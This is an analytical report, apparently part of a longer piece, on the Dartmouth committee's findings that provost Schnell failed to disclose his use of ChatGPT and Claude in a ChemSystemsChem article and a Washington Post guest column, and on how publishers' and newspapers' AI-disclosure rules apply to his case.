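Farid works in digital forensics, which includes detecting manipulated images and recordings. He won a college prize for that work, according to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026). Orner teaches writing and Whaley studies language, so both have useful background for judging how far an edit changes a text. None of the five holds a post in chemistry or mathematical biology. That would have made it harder to judge whether AI edits had affected the science in Schnell's papers, though it hardly matters for deciding whether he disclosed his AI use.

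Beilock called the committee "independent, faculty-led." Four of its five members are Dartmouth professors, so "faculty-led" is accurate. Its independence is harder to assess, because every member had some tie to the college and several had ties to the provost's office.

Kotz was Schnell's immediate predecessor. He had been interim provost for six months in 2021 before being appointed permanently, and said in 2024 that he looked forward to helping his successor make a smooth transition (Dartmouth's *David Kotz ’86 to Finish Term as Provost in June* (2024)). A former provost knows what the job demands, but he may also have opinions about how his successor is doing it. Kotz had also worked closely with Beilock, who called Kotz's support and partnership "invaluable" to her first two years as president in her announcement of Schnell's appointment.

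Harris helped choose Schnell as provost. Dartmouth's *Preparing for a Provost Transition* lists her among the 14 members of the search advisory committee. That could have made her reluctant to find fault with him, or keen to distance herself from the choice. As a trustee, she sits on the board that appoints Dartmouth's presidents, so she was less dependent on Beilock than the four professors were.

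The other known ties are weaker. The Dartmouth's *Wybourne named interim provost* (2012) reports that Whaley joined the provost's office in 2011 and became interim vice provost the next year, but that was 13 years before Schnell arrived. Farid left Dartmouth in 2019 for the University of California, Berkeley, and came back in 2026, when Schnell was provost (Dartmouth's *Hany Farid*).

None of this is evidence that anyone was biased, and the ties could have influenced the committee for or against Schnell. The professors might have gone easy on him because he was still provost while they investigated him. A more basic problem is that Beilock had appointed Schnell and then convened the committee and set its questions and deadline. A panel from another university would have been more clearly independent of both.

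### Four questions in 26 days

Beilock publicly asked for "a rigorous, objective review" that would measure Schnell's AI use against his publishers' criteria. Her formal charge to the committee was broader and contained four questions:

- Did Schnell meet his publishers' requirements on AI use and disclosure?
- How did he use AI in his academic and published writings?
- Was he honest about his AI use?
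- Would his AI use violate Dartmouth policy?

The committee's charge covered only what Schnell had published since becoming provost in July 2025. ChatGPT had been available for more than two and a half years by then, and Schnell was a dean at Notre Dame during that time. The committee did not consider what he published there.

Beilock wanted answers by October 21, which gave the committee 26 days. It delivered its report on October 27. The members wrote that a complete review in such a short time "would have been impossible." Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since taking office, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming.

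### Choosing which writings to examine

The committee first limited itself to published pieces of which Schnell was the sole or lead author, and for which it could readily establish his AI use and a possible violation. Leaving out papers led by someone else made sense, because a co-author might have been the one using AI. According to the committee's report to Dartmouth's president, the members then concentrated on pieces that met three conditions:

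1. When Schnell submitted the piece, the publisher either barred AI use or required authors to disclose it.
2. His own communications or his Claude records indicated that he had used AI to edit his work.
3. The published piece had an incomplete AI disclosure or none.

A piece that meets all three conditions is already very close to being a violation. The committee was looking for probable violations rather than a representative sample of Schnell's work. That was a reasonable way to answer the first question, because one clear violation is enough to show that he did not always meet his publishers' requirements, but it is a poor way to answer the second, about how he used AI in his writings generally.

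The committee found that Schnell had failed to meet publishers' requirements in "at least two instances," the chemistry article and the Washington Post column. This finding doesn't establish how many of the 30 writings broke the rules. The total could be as low as two or as high as the number of pieces whose publishers had a rule on AI.

If the committee did not focus on a piece, we cannot tell from that whether Schnell used AI on it. If he had used a personal ChatGPT account to rewrite an essay for a magazine that required disclosure, and had never mentioned this in an email, the committee would have had no record of the AI use. It would have passed over that essay, just as it would have passed over one he wrote entirely by himself.

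The student newspaper's results partly fill this gap, because they suggest that AI wording was common in his 2026 work and not confined to two texts. But a Pangram score cannot show whether a publisher required disclosure, so the figures do not show how many of the nine broke a rule.

Because the committee did not use AI detectors, Schnell could not answer its findings by pointing to false positives or to bias against non-native speakers. But the committee also gave up a way to choose which pieces to examine more closely, which it could have done without treating detector scores as proof. It depended instead on whatever records were available.

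### The Claude logs, the emails and the laptop

The Claude logs were the best of those records. Schnell typed the prompts to get work done, not to defend himself, so they are more reliable than his later descriptions of how he used AI. They also show what help he wanted. For the chemistry article, he asked Claude to look for scientific problems and correct the text.

The logs covered only one AI product. They presumably contain nothing from Schnell's first five months as provost, because Dartmouth did not announce its agreement with Anthropic until December 2025. A prompt shows only what he asked for. To know how much Claude changed a text, one also needs Claude's answer and the version Schnell published.

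The emails the committee cites include Schnell's September 22 message to Beilock and his October 6 message to the chemistry journal. He wrote both after the student newspaper published its investigation, when he knew people were questioning his work. They are therefore weaker evidence of what he did than the logs, but they are directly relevant to whether he was honest about it.

Schnell also let the committee inspect his Dartmouth laptop, though this was no substitute for having the logs. A laptop may hold drafts and other files, but AI companies generally store users' conversations on their own servers, and reading them requires access to the user's account.

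### What Schnell did not provide

The committee complained of "insufficient cooperation from the Provost." He did not provide the logs it had requested from the personal LLM accounts he used for his academic and public writings. The members wrote that he also did not make himself available to discuss his AI use at the time they requested, or propose other times.

The missing logs matter because Schnell told both Semafor and the chemistry journal that he had used ChatGPT, while the logs the committee reviewed came from Claude. In one Claude prompt, he said he was enclosing a version of a response that he had asked ChatGPT to write. The committee could see from this that he was moving text between the two tools, but not what he had asked ChatGPT to do.

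His ChatGPT conversations would probably have been the best evidence about the Post column. They might have helped him by confirming what he told Semafor, or they might have shown that ChatGPT wrote much of the piece. He may have withheld them because they were damaging, because his account contained private material, or because a lawyer advised him to. Neither privacy nor legal advice about the logs explains why he did not offer another time to meet.

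Schnell's side is largely missing. When the Associated Press asked for comment after the resignation, he referred questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately respond, according to the story ABC News carried. He had defended how he used AI in earlier statements, but he made them before the committee complained about his cooperation, so he did not address that complaint in them.

The college could read Schnell's Claude logs because he had used the account it provided. If a professor had done the same work entirely through a personal account and declined to share the logs, the committee would have had little more than emails. Colleges that rely on such logs will find it easier to investigate people who use the approved tool than those who avoid it.

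The committee members acknowledged that their findings rested on "the limited factfinding completed to date" and that Schnell might have further relevant information. That wording allowed for more investigation, but the next day Beilock announced Schnell's resignation and wrote that the committee had completed its work.

Schnell was responsible for only some of the gaps. He withheld his personal logs and did not meet the committee when asked, but Beilock set the short deadline. With more time, the members could have gone through the rest of the 30 pieces, checked each publisher's rules and asked co-authors or editors for drafts, all without access to his personal accounts.

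### The overall conclusion

The committee concluded that Schnell had "used AI to meaningfully alter his writing" in violation of at least one publication's rules, and that he had clearly violated a national newspaper's policy by not disclosing his AI use. It also found that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and fell short of Dartmouth's Code of Ethical Conduct, its Academic Honor Principle and the professionalism policy of its Geisel School of Medicine. The medical school's policy presumably applied because Schnell was to hold a faculty appointment there as well as in mathematics, as Dartmouth (2025) said when it announced his appointment as provost.

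The committee's phrase "meaningfully alter" means that AI changed Schnell's writing in ways that mattered, not that AI wrote it from scratch. The committee's main objection was that he had not followed his publishers' rules or been open about what he did. The same use of Claude might have been within the chemistry journal's rules if the journal had received a full disclosure. Some descriptions of the finding are broader than the committee's wording. Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) says in its opening summary that the committee determined that he "overused" AI, which suggests that some smaller amount would have been acceptable.

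The members also said they were not following the procedures for assessing complaints under the three Dartmouth policies and were not recommending disciplinary action. They compared Schnell's conduct with the standards and gave the president their opinion. Dartmouth did not convict Schnell of an honor code violation, because no body with the power to do that had heard a case against him.

Beilock quoted the overall conclusion in her October 28 letter to the campus and linked to the full report. Dartmouth's announcement did not mention that the committee had reviewed only some of Schnell's writings, that it lacked his personal AI logs, or that it was not conducting a disciplinary procedure.

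## What did he leave undisclosed in the chemistry article?

Schnell published the chemistry article without disclosing any AI use, though by his own account he had used ChatGPT on it. In its report to Dartmouth's president, the committee said that after peer reviewers asked for major revisions, he had also used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript, troubleshoot computer code and generate figures. Schnell told Beilock that the rules did not require a disclosure in his case. The journal's publisher, Wiley, did let authors use AI for grammar and general editing without disclosing it. But correcting code and generating figures go beyond that, so he should have disclosed at least that help, whether or not the edits to his prose also required disclosure.

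### A paper about reaction acceleration

The article's full title is "Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics." Chemical kinetics is the study of how fast reactions go. In calculus, a reaction's rate is the first derivative of the amount of product, and its acceleration, or how fast the rate changes, is the second.

Suppose a reaction makes 1 gram of product in the first minute, 3 in the second and 5 in the third. Its rate is rising by 2 grams per minute every minute. Most simple reactions slow down as the ingredients run out, so their acceleration is negative. When a reaction speeds up, there is usually another process involved, such as a product that helps to make more of itself.

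The word "reviving" suggests that Schnell thinks chemists have neglected the second derivative. One reason may be that it is hard to measure. A 5 percent error that turned the 4-gram reading into 4.2 would change the two acceleration figures from 2 and 2 to 2.2 and 1.6. Calculating accelerations from real measurements therefore requires careful computer code, and Schnell asked Claude to correct code, among other things.

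### What he asked Claude to do

The committee quotes five of Schnell's prompts, and in some he asks for several kinds of help at once. In the broadest, he gave Claude the files containing the paper's text and wrote, "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo." A repo, or repository, is a collection of files, usually code and data, that other scientists can use to repeat an analysis. Schnell was letting Claude edit the text and code directly rather than only suggest changes.

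The prompt does not specify the corrections. They might have come from the reviewers, from Schnell, or from Claude's earlier suggestions. Claude's work was close to clerical if Schnell had already worked out what needed fixing, but Claude contributed much more to the paper if it found the problems as well as fixing them.

Schnell did ask Claude to tell him what it changed "so that I can take a look into it." In another prompt he said he had made the corrections to the introduction, apparently by himself. Both remarks fit his statement to The Dartmouth that AI was not a "substitute" for his own judgment. They show he meant to stay in charge of the text, but not how closely he checked Claude's changes.

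Schnell asked Claude for both trivial and substantial work on the figures. He wanted the legend removed from figure 5 because the caption already contained the same information, and he pointed out that the label "nominal 95%" was on top of a blue line. A human assistant could have made those changes in minutes without understanding the chemistry. But when he handed over the files, he also asked Claude for any new figures it had to generate, and the committee found that he used it to generate figures.

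Two other prompts were about the science. In one, Schnell asked Claude to imagine that it was a reviewer with expertise in nonlinear chemical dynamics and to write a referee report, the assessment a journal gets from an outside expert before deciding whether to publish. In the other, he asked whether Claude found any "scientific issue," problem or contradiction that should stop him from submitting. Researchers often ask colleagues for this kind of criticism, which can improve a paper but can also change its claims.

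The remaining prompt concerned a "response," presumably the letter answering the reviewers' comments. Schnell told Claude that he had asked ChatGPT to write a version, enclosed it, and asked whether Claude would now change anything in "your version." So both models had drafted a letter of the kind reviewers use partly to judge whether an author has understood their objections. Schnell may still have written the final letter himself.

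### Which uses did Wiley's rule cover?

*Wiley AI Guidelines* (April 2025), the publisher's general guidance for authors, requires anyone who has used AI "to develop any portion of a manuscript" to describe that use "transparently and in detail," normally in the methods section or the acknowledgments. It exempts tools that improve "spelling, grammar, and general editing."

Other Wiley journals used almost the same words, including Angewandte Chemie Novit in its July 2025 *Notice to Authors*. Wiley-VCH, the German branch of Wiley, publishes both that chemistry journal and ChemSystemsChem. The committee found that the policies in force at submission, acceptance and publication all required disclosure of "AI use of this kind," but it did not rule on each of Schnell's uses separately. Each use compares with Wiley's wording roughly as follows.

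| Kind of help | What Schnell asked for | Did he need to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Corrections made directly in the manuscript files | Yes, if they went beyond grammar and general editing |
| Code | Corrections to the repository | Very probably |
| Figures | A tidier figure 5, and new figures if necessary | Probably not for the tidying, but yes for new figures |
| Scientific checking | A mock referee report and a search for problems | Yes, if the answers changed the paper's content |
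| Replies to reviewers | A comparison of ChatGPT's version with Claude's | Unclear |

Language is the hardest case because Wiley's guidance does not define the "general editing" it exempts. The exemption clearly covers fixing "the rate are changing" but not asking an LLM for a new paragraph. An author and an editor could disagree in good faith about whether it covers having a model rephrase every sentence for clarity.

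The code is easier to judge, because no ordinary meaning of "general editing" includes repairing a program that produces a paper's results. If the paper reports what the code calculated, it would be hard to argue that correcting the code did not develop "any portion" of the paper just because the repository is separate from the manuscript. The April guidance also forbids authors to use generative AI to "create, alter, or manipulate original research data and results." That ban is presumably aimed at fabrication rather than bug fixes, which change a result only when the old one was wrong. Nothing in the five prompts suggests that Schnell asked Claude to invent data.

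Angewandte Chemie Novit prohibits all AI-generated images and attributes the ban to company guidelines. Its examples are image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney, which produce a picture from a description. An LLM normally makes a scientific graph by writing code that plots the author's numbers, and anyone can rerun that code to check the graph. If Claude made Schnell's figures that way, the ban probably did not apply, but he still had to disclose that he used Claude to make them.

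Under the guidance, authors should record whether an AI tool "impacted key arguments or conclusions." Schnell therefore had little to disclose about the scientific checking if Claude's mock report found nothing wrong, but the journal would have wanted to know if the report led him to change a claim. The rule on manuscripts may not cover a reply to reviewers, which is not part of the published article. But the guidance also includes a more general instruction to disclose AI use when submitting to a Wiley journal, and an editor could read that as including the reply.

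### When did Wiley start requiring disclosure?

The committee concluded from Wiley's policies that the publisher had required authors to disclose AI use since at least 2023. That would be early, but many academic publishers adopted the same two principles after ChatGPT appeared: an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and human authors must disclose their use of one.

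Other evidence confirms that the rule predates 2025, the year in which Schnell thought it had begun. A Wiley editor's slides for a September 2024 talk on publishing ethics (Mayer, 2024) contain the same condition about authors who have used AI tools "to develop any portion" of a manuscript. The slides are too recent to confirm the committee's date of 2023, but they show that Wiley was already explaining the rule to researchers in 2024.

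Wiley then expanded its advice several times during 2025. It issued guidance for book authors in March. The general guidance followed in April and asked authors to record which tools they used and how they had checked the output. In late October, Wiley published a longer guide for research authors, editors and peer reviewers. UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* (2025), a notice from a British association of librarians and publishers, says the guide gave practical examples of when and how to disclose AI use. The notice also reports that 84 percent of researchers were using AI, and that 73 percent of respondents to a Wiley study wanted guidance from publishers. Evidently, many authors were unsure about the rules, even though the basic duty to disclose AI use was not new.

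### The email of September 22

Schnell explained the missing disclosure in a September 22 email to Beilock. He said he had relied on author instructions from before 2025 and had changed the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors," which the publisher had updated to request AI disclosures. He added that the new instructions required disclosure only if AI was used to develop a paper or for "substantive edits or a translation," which he said "wasn't the case."

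One of the email's two defenses is that the requirement was new and Schnell had missed it. The committee "did not find support" for his claim that disclosure became mandatory only in 2025, and Mayer's slides contradict it. The claim has some basis, since Wiley did rewrite its guidance that year. Schnell may also have been remembering a version from before 2023, or a page of instructions that did not repeat Wiley's rule.

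Even if he had been right about 2025, the date would not have helped him much. The prompts in the logs presumably date from December 2025 or later, after Wiley had issued its April guidance and October guide. In one prompt, Schnell said he was getting ready to submit the paper to ChemSystemsChem. He may have meant the revised version, but if he meant the original, he prepared the whole submission after the 2025 changes. Either way, the new instructions, which he admitted he did not read, were available to him while he was using Claude on the article.

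His other defense is that the rule did not cover his use of AI. By his own summary, an author had to disclose "substantive edits," and the committee found that he had used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript. He and the committee therefore largely agree on what the rule said but disagree about how much Claude changed. The committee's view carries more weight because it had the logs, but its report quotes only Schnell's requests and does not compare any passage of the article with an earlier draft. Outside readers therefore can't check from the report whether the edits were substantial.

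That word doesn't matter for the code and the figures. Schnell's summary of the rule also included "developing the paper with AI," and making a paper's figures seems to count as developing it. He mentioned neither the code nor the figures in the parts of the email that the committee quotes. He conceded that disclosure would have been the best approach, which suggests that he thought the question was less clear-cut than "This wasn't the case" implies.

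### The email of October 6

Two weeks later, Schnell wrote to the journal. The article had been out for 20 days, and the committee had been working for 11. He said he had used ChatGPT "to assist with language refinement and improve exposition." He had also used it to review Python code and the documentation for reproducing his results, and to check that the manuscript, supporting information and figures were consistent with one another.

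His October 6 description was fuller than his September 18 statement to the student newspaper, which did not mention code in the passages that The Floating Continent quotes. If he had printed that description in the article's acknowledgments, he would have come much closer to meeting Wiley's rule. The email also weakens what he had told Beilock, because Wiley's wording does not exempt reviewing code.

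But in the email he named only ChatGPT, which he said he had used to polish the language and check the work for consistency. The committee noted that he "did not disclose his use of Claude." Schnell had asked Claude to change the manuscript files directly and had used it to generate figures.

The email did not fully disclose even his use of ChatGPT. Schnell had told Claude that ChatGPT wrote a version of the response to reviewers, but he did not mention this to the journal. He may have thought readers did not need to know because the response was not part of the article, but that would not explain why he left out Claude's work on the article itself. He may have forgotten which tool he used for which task, which is easy to do when moving text between two tools, but he could have checked the logs of his Claude account.

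A complete disclosure could have been short. It might have said that the author used Claude and ChatGPT to edit the text and review the code, used Claude to correct files and generate certain figures, and checked all the changes himself.

### Has the journal corrected the article?

It is unclear whether ChemSystemsChem has corrected or annotated the article since Schnell's email. *Wiley AI Guidelines* allows post-publication requests for missing information about AI use, and it lets the journal's editor, or whoever else is responsible for editorial policy, decide whether the use was acceptable. The simplest remedy would be to add a disclosure. The committee criticized Schnell's failure to disclose AI use in the article but did not say that the chemistry was wrong.

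The editor might also do nothing. Angewandte Chemie Novit, for example, corrects scientifically incorrect or incomplete information but doesn't publish minor corrections, and journals could reasonably differ over whether a missing AI disclosure is minor. If ChemSystemsChem added a statement based only on the October 6 email, the article would disclose the use of ChatGPT but not Claude.

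## Did the Washington Post column break the newspaper's rules?

The committee found that the column broke the Post's rules. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not use AI on their submissions, and Schnell said he had used ChatGPT on his. This breach is easier to establish than the one at the chemistry journal because the Post's rule doesn't exempt light editing. But opinion pages disagree about which AI help is acceptable. Two weeks after the Post ran Schnell's column, the Wall Street Journal defended a contributor who said he writes everything with AI.

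### The Post's rule for guest writers

A Post spokesperson told Albergotti in August 2026 that guest writers must confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software."

"Created" covers a column that an LLM writes from a prompt, and "manipulated" covers one that a person writes and an LLM then changes. The rule sets no minimum amount of change. Taken literally, "editing software" might even include a word processor's spell checker, which the Post presumably allows.

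It is unclear how writers give this confirmation or exactly what Schnell confirmed. If he agreed to the wording the spokesperson quoted, his confirmation contradicts what he later told Semafor. He may have overlooked the wording, or thought "manipulated" meant something worse than polishing.

The Washington Post has a separate, looser AI policy, but it covers the paper's own journalism, so Schnell could not have relied on it. On its policies and standards page, the Post describes AI as a tool to "support and accelerate our work," for example by translating or by sifting through thousands of images. It also promises to be open about how and when it uses AI.

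The Post also planned to use AI to help amateurs write opinion pieces. Government Technology's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns* describes Ember, a writing coach with a sidebar for parts of a column such as an "early thesis" and a "memorable ending." An AI assistant would ask the writer "developmental questions." A coach that only asks questions leaves the wording to the writer but can still influence the argument, so the plan is somewhat at odds with a rule against AI in guest submissions. It is unclear whether the Post ever launched Ember.

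### The committee's finding

The committee listed the column in its report to Dartmouth's president as the second instance of a broken publication policy, after the chemistry article. In the summary, it wrote that Schnell failed to disclose his AI use "in clear violation of a national newspaper's stated policy." It described the other breach in the same sentence but did not use the word "clear" for it.

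The difference between the two rules probably explains that. Wiley exempts general editing, so Schnell could argue that his use of AI on the chemistry article was too minor to count. The Post has no such exemption, and he had already told Semafor that he used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. By his account he did this before submitting the column, so the Post's later rounds of editing, which he mentioned in his defense, don't affect whether he broke the rule.

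Schnell's reply to Semafor would have been enough for the committee to include the column in its review. But the committee didn't have the logs of his personal accounts, so unless he also used his Dartmouth Claude account on the column, it would have had little evidence of how much AI had changed the text. It could still be confident that he broke the rule, whether ChatGPT had altered three sentences or most of the piece.

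Schnell's best defense would be that nobody follows such a broad rule literally. If the Post overlooks spelling checkers, a writer might reasonably expect it to overlook a grammar check by ChatGPT too. But that defense doesn't extend to using an LLM to refine arguments, because this changes how a column makes its case, and it would be hard to say that isn't "manipulating" the text.

The committee's phrase about failing to disclose is slightly misleading, because the Post's rule is a ban. Schnell could have satisfied Wiley by describing how he used AI, but the same description would have shown the Post's editors that his column did not qualify. He needed to keep ChatGPT out of the column or ask the editors for an exception.

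### How the Post responded

The Post's spokesperson cited the rule but did not comment on the 17 guest pieces that Pangram had flagged, including Schnell's, so the newspaper did not say whether it thought he had broken the rule. It is unclear whether the Post later added an editor's note to the column or took any other action.

The Financial Times, which bans AI from the writing process, had handled a similar problem more openly earlier that month. After readers questioned whether AI had written a guest column, the newspaper added a note to it and conceded that AI had helped shorten it. Shortening a column is arguably a smaller intervention than refining its arguments, so by that standard Schnell's column would have deserved a note too.

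The Post had some reason to be cautious, since a detector score alone does not prove that a contributor broke the rule. But that reason was weaker in Schnell's case than in most of the others, because he had confirmed using ChatGPT. The Post could have told readers this without relying on Pangram.

### Stanley Druckenmiller and the Wall Street Journal

On Monday, August 24, the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak," the column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that started the debate over AI in guest pieces. The column attracted attention immediately because it criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was Druckenmiller's protégé.

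Readers soon noticed the prose as well. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that commenters posted Pangram results and pointed out sentences of the form "it's not X, but Y," which they took as a sign of AI writing. In one passage, Druckenmiller considered a 5.5 percent yield on 30-year bonds and concluded, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Pangram gave the piece a score of 100 percent, the same as Schnell's column.

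Jeff Stein, a reporter at NOTUS, called Druckenmiller to ask whether a chatbot had produced that line. Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI but said he was "not embarrassed by it" and did not see why it was relevant. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message."

According to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026), the newspaper said that Druckenmiller had not violated its policies. Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor, asks for an original argument from an author with standing. He said that the Journal had long known Druckenmiller and that the piece was undoubtedly his "genuine opinion." The newspaper did not tell readers about the AI use when it published the piece, and it did not add a disclosure after Druckenmiller confirmed it. A company spokeswoman said that the newsroom follows different standards from the editorial page.

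Gigot's statement conflates an original argument with a genuine opinion. A person can sincerely agree with an argument that an LLM came up with. Druckenmiller's long relationship with the newspaper is good evidence that he believed what he signed, but it doesn't show that he came up with the argument himself. Harrison Dupré writes that Druckenmiller used AI "to help form his argument," though in the remarks she quotes he speaks only of writing with it.

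The defense is strongest when readers mainly want to know what a particular person thinks. A famous investor's public break with his protégé is news even if someone else chose the words. Schnell's position as a provost also gave weight to his views on universities, but few Post readers would have known those views already. They had to judge his proposal mostly by the reasons he gave, and ChatGPT had helped refine some of those reasons.

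Gigot later made a different argument in his own column, writing that it "wouldn't be honest" for him "to grandstand that our contributors never use a tool like AI" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). He has a point, because readers may trust guest columns more than they should if a newspaper announces a ban it can't enforce. But that is a better argument for disclosing AI use than for keeping quiet about it. Once Druckenmiller had confirmed that he used AI, the Journal could have added a one-line note without policing anyone else.

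### What other newspapers allow

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a publication that covers the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would do as the Journal had done. None of those who responded would, Abu-Fadel reports. The survey shows that several large newspapers had chosen stricter rules, but it doesn't show that the Journal was alone among the 24, because editors with looser rules may have been less inclined to answer.

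The table compares some of these rules with what Schnell told Semafor. It includes the Financial Times, which is British.

| Newspaper | Rule for guest pieces | Would Schnell's column have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | The writer confirms that AI did not create or manipulate the piece | No |
| New York Times | No AI in developing and drafting | Probably not |
| Financial Times | No AI in the writing process | No |
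| USA Today | No AI help beyond basic spelling and grammar checks | No, because ChatGPT also refined arguments |
| Los Angeles Times | AI allowed for research and reporting, but no generated text | Not if ChatGPT supplied any wording |
| Wall Street Journal | The argument must be the author's own | Yes, if it was |

USA Today would not have objected if Schnell had used ChatGPT only to check his grammar, but nearly all of these newspapers would have objected to his using it to refine his arguments. Chris Jones, who edits the Chicago Tribune's editorial page, said he wanted "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans," and "honed" means much the same as Schnell's "refine."

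Editors find these rules hard to enforce. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post screens letters and columns with Grammarly's AI detector, but is certain her newspaper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Helen Jung of the Oregonian has tried detectors and does not consider them especially reliable. Brandon McGinley, who ran the opinion section of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette before it closed, said he and his one colleague had relied on "gut."

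Contributors seldom volunteer the information either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram to check 45,000 opinion pieces from the Post, the Times and the Journal. They were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as the same newspapers' news articles, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures. The researchers also checked 100 flagged newspaper articles by hand and found that only five disclosed any AI use. Some of the 100 may have been false positives, but probably not many, because Pangram rarely flags human writing.

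Schnell's silence was therefore common, and most contributors who also stayed silent never had to explain themselves. He may look unlucky, but the Post's requirement still applied to him. The Post presumably asks contributors for a confirmation because a newspaper that can't reliably detect AI has to depend on their word.

### What the rules protect

An editor might restrict AI to ensure that a column gives the author's real opinion, to keep it in the author's own words, or to let readers know how it was written, and these aims can conflict.

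Suppose a retired nurse wants to argue that hospitals should publish their staffing levels. She gives an LLM a page of notes, and it writes a column that she fully agrees with. An editor could publish it under Gigot's standard, because the argument came from her notes and her career gives her standing to make it.

The magazine Undark would turn the nurse down, because its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* rules out text that AI tools have generated or line-edited. The Stimson Center, a think tank, asks its authors to disclose "any and all AI usage," according to its *Final AI Policy for Publications December 2025* (2025). The nurse could meet that requirement with a short note, but Stimson also considers whether a piece has the author's "authentic voice" and might reject hers for lacking it. Stimson stops publishing authors whose work repeatedly raises concerns about undisclosed AI use.

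Now suppose the LLM suggests the argument and the nurse writes every word herself. Undark lets contributors experiment with AI for brainstorming, so she might be within its rules. She would have more trouble meeting Gigot's standard because the argument was not originally hers, though he couldn't easily find out. Stimson would want her to disclose the help, even though the piece contains no AI wording.

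Rules about wording also help protect the author's opinion. If the nurse writes that publishing staffing levels "might" save lives, then asks an LLM for a stronger sentence and it changes "might" to "will," she is now making a claim she may not believe. She could catch the change by reading carefully, but she wouldn't have needed to if she had rewritten the sentence herself.

The usual objection to these rules is that newspapers have long accepted ghostwriting. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, cites the newsletter writer Richard Tofel, who sees AI-written opinion pieces as similar to ghostwritten ones. The Post's confirmation, as its spokesperson quoted it, does not mention human ghostwriters. Schnell could have given it truthfully if a college speechwriter had written his entire column without AI, but not after writing the column himself and asking ChatGPT to improve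 it. The rule therefore does little to guarantee that readers get the author's own words.

Kennedy says authors should do their own writing or, failing that, offer "full transparency" about who did it. That would apply to speechwriters as well as to ChatGPT. The Media Copilot, the site that published Abu-Fadel's article, does something similar. An AI tool drafted the article and Abu-Fadel edited it. The site credits both and explains the process at the end of the article.

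Jung, at the Oregonian, also took the comparison with ghostwriting seriously. Communications staff already write or heavily edit opinion pieces for executives and public officials, so she thought it would be hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with AI. She would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the argument or the draft. By her standard, Schnell's column might have been acceptable if his account is complete and ChatGPT only improved an essay he had already written. But he submitted it to the Post, which did not allow contributors to use AI even to improve their own drafts.

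## Was he honest about it, and which Dartmouth standards applied?

Beilock asked the committee whether Schnell had been honest about his AI use and whether that use would violate Dartmouth policy. In its summary, the committee said he "was not forthcoming" and "fell short of the standards" in three college policies, but it did not accuse him of lying or of violating the policies. All three policies call for honesty, but none mentions AI. Dartmouth's rules for students are much more specific, and a student who did what Schnell did would almost certainly have broken them.

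### What "not forthcoming" rests on

A person can fail to be forthcoming without saying anything false, by holding back information that others could reasonably expect. The committee listed its finding that Schnell was not forthcoming separately from the missing disclosures, so it probably meant how he responded once people began asking about his writing. Its summary gives no reasons for the finding, and neither does Beilock's letter on Dartmouth's website, which only quotes it. But the committee's report to Dartmouth's president compares two of his emails with the Claude logs, and his statements to the press can be compared with them too.

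| Whom he told | What he said | What the records showed | Omission or false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, August | ChatGPT refined a few arguments in the column and checked the grammar | The committee had no logs from his personal accounts | Neither shown |
| The student newspaper, September 18 | He used AI for language, copyediting, clarity and organization | He also used Claude for code and figures | Omission at most |
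| Beilock, September 22 | He had not used AI on the chemistry article in ways that required disclosure | Claude substantially edited the manuscript, and he used it for code and figures | The committee's finding contradicts him |
| The chemistry journal, October 6 | He used ChatGPT for language, code review and consistency checks | He also used Claude | Omission |

Only the email to Beilock conflicts with the records, and even that was not a lie unless Schnell knew it was false. He may have believed that edits he had asked for and looked over were not "substantive." He may also have been sincerely wrong about when Wiley began requiring disclosure. Leaving out the figures is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

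Everything Schnell told the journal may be true, but he left out Claude. An AI disclosure is supposed to name the tools used, so an editor who read about ChatGPT would naturally assume that it was the only one. That makes this omission more misleading than the one in his statement to the student newspaper, which described his habits in general. But an attempt to hide Claude was unlikely to work, because the logs were in an account the college had given him and the committee was already at work. Carelessness is therefore at least as plausible as concealment, unless he didn't realize that the college could read the logs.

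Schnell never denied using AI. He told Semafor about using ChatGPT a month before the committee existed, and he later gave the committee his college laptop. But he generally spoke about his AI use only after someone else had raised it, and his email to the journal didn't mention Claude. He held back most clearly during the review, when he refused the committee's request for the logs of his personal accounts. He may have had a good reason to refuse, but it is still accurate to call him "not forthcoming" for doing so.

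### The Code of Ethical Conduct

Dartmouth College's *Code of Ethical Conduct* applies to trustees, faculty, staff and student employees, so it covered the provost. Most of it concerns college business, including gifts from suppliers, antitrust law and expense reports, but it also commits everyone it covers to honesty and to "the highest standards of quality and integrity." The college last revised it in August 2025, shortly after Schnell arrived, and it still contains nothing about AI.

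According to one passage, "even the appearance of misconduct" can severely damage Dartmouth's reputation. A provost could fall short of that standard because of bad press alone, even if he had followed every publisher's rules. If the committee relied on this passage, its finding adds little to what newspapers had already reported.

The code's more specific clause on cooperation says employees "should cooperate fully in the investigation of any misconduct." According to the committee, Schnell did not. He could argue that Beilock had called for a review, not a misconduct investigation, and that a duty to cooperate does not extend to private accounts. The second argument is fairly weak, because the committee said he had used those accounts for his academic and public writings.

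### The Academic Honor Principle

Dartmouth College's *Academic Honor Principle* (2023) is three sentences long. It makes all faculty, staff and students responsible for "a culture of integrity, honesty, and respect" in their teaching, studies, scholarship and creative work. The faculty adopted it in October 2023 to replace a principle from 1962. It doesn't mention AI, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. It leaves lists of violations and penalties to the separate policies of Dartmouth's schools.

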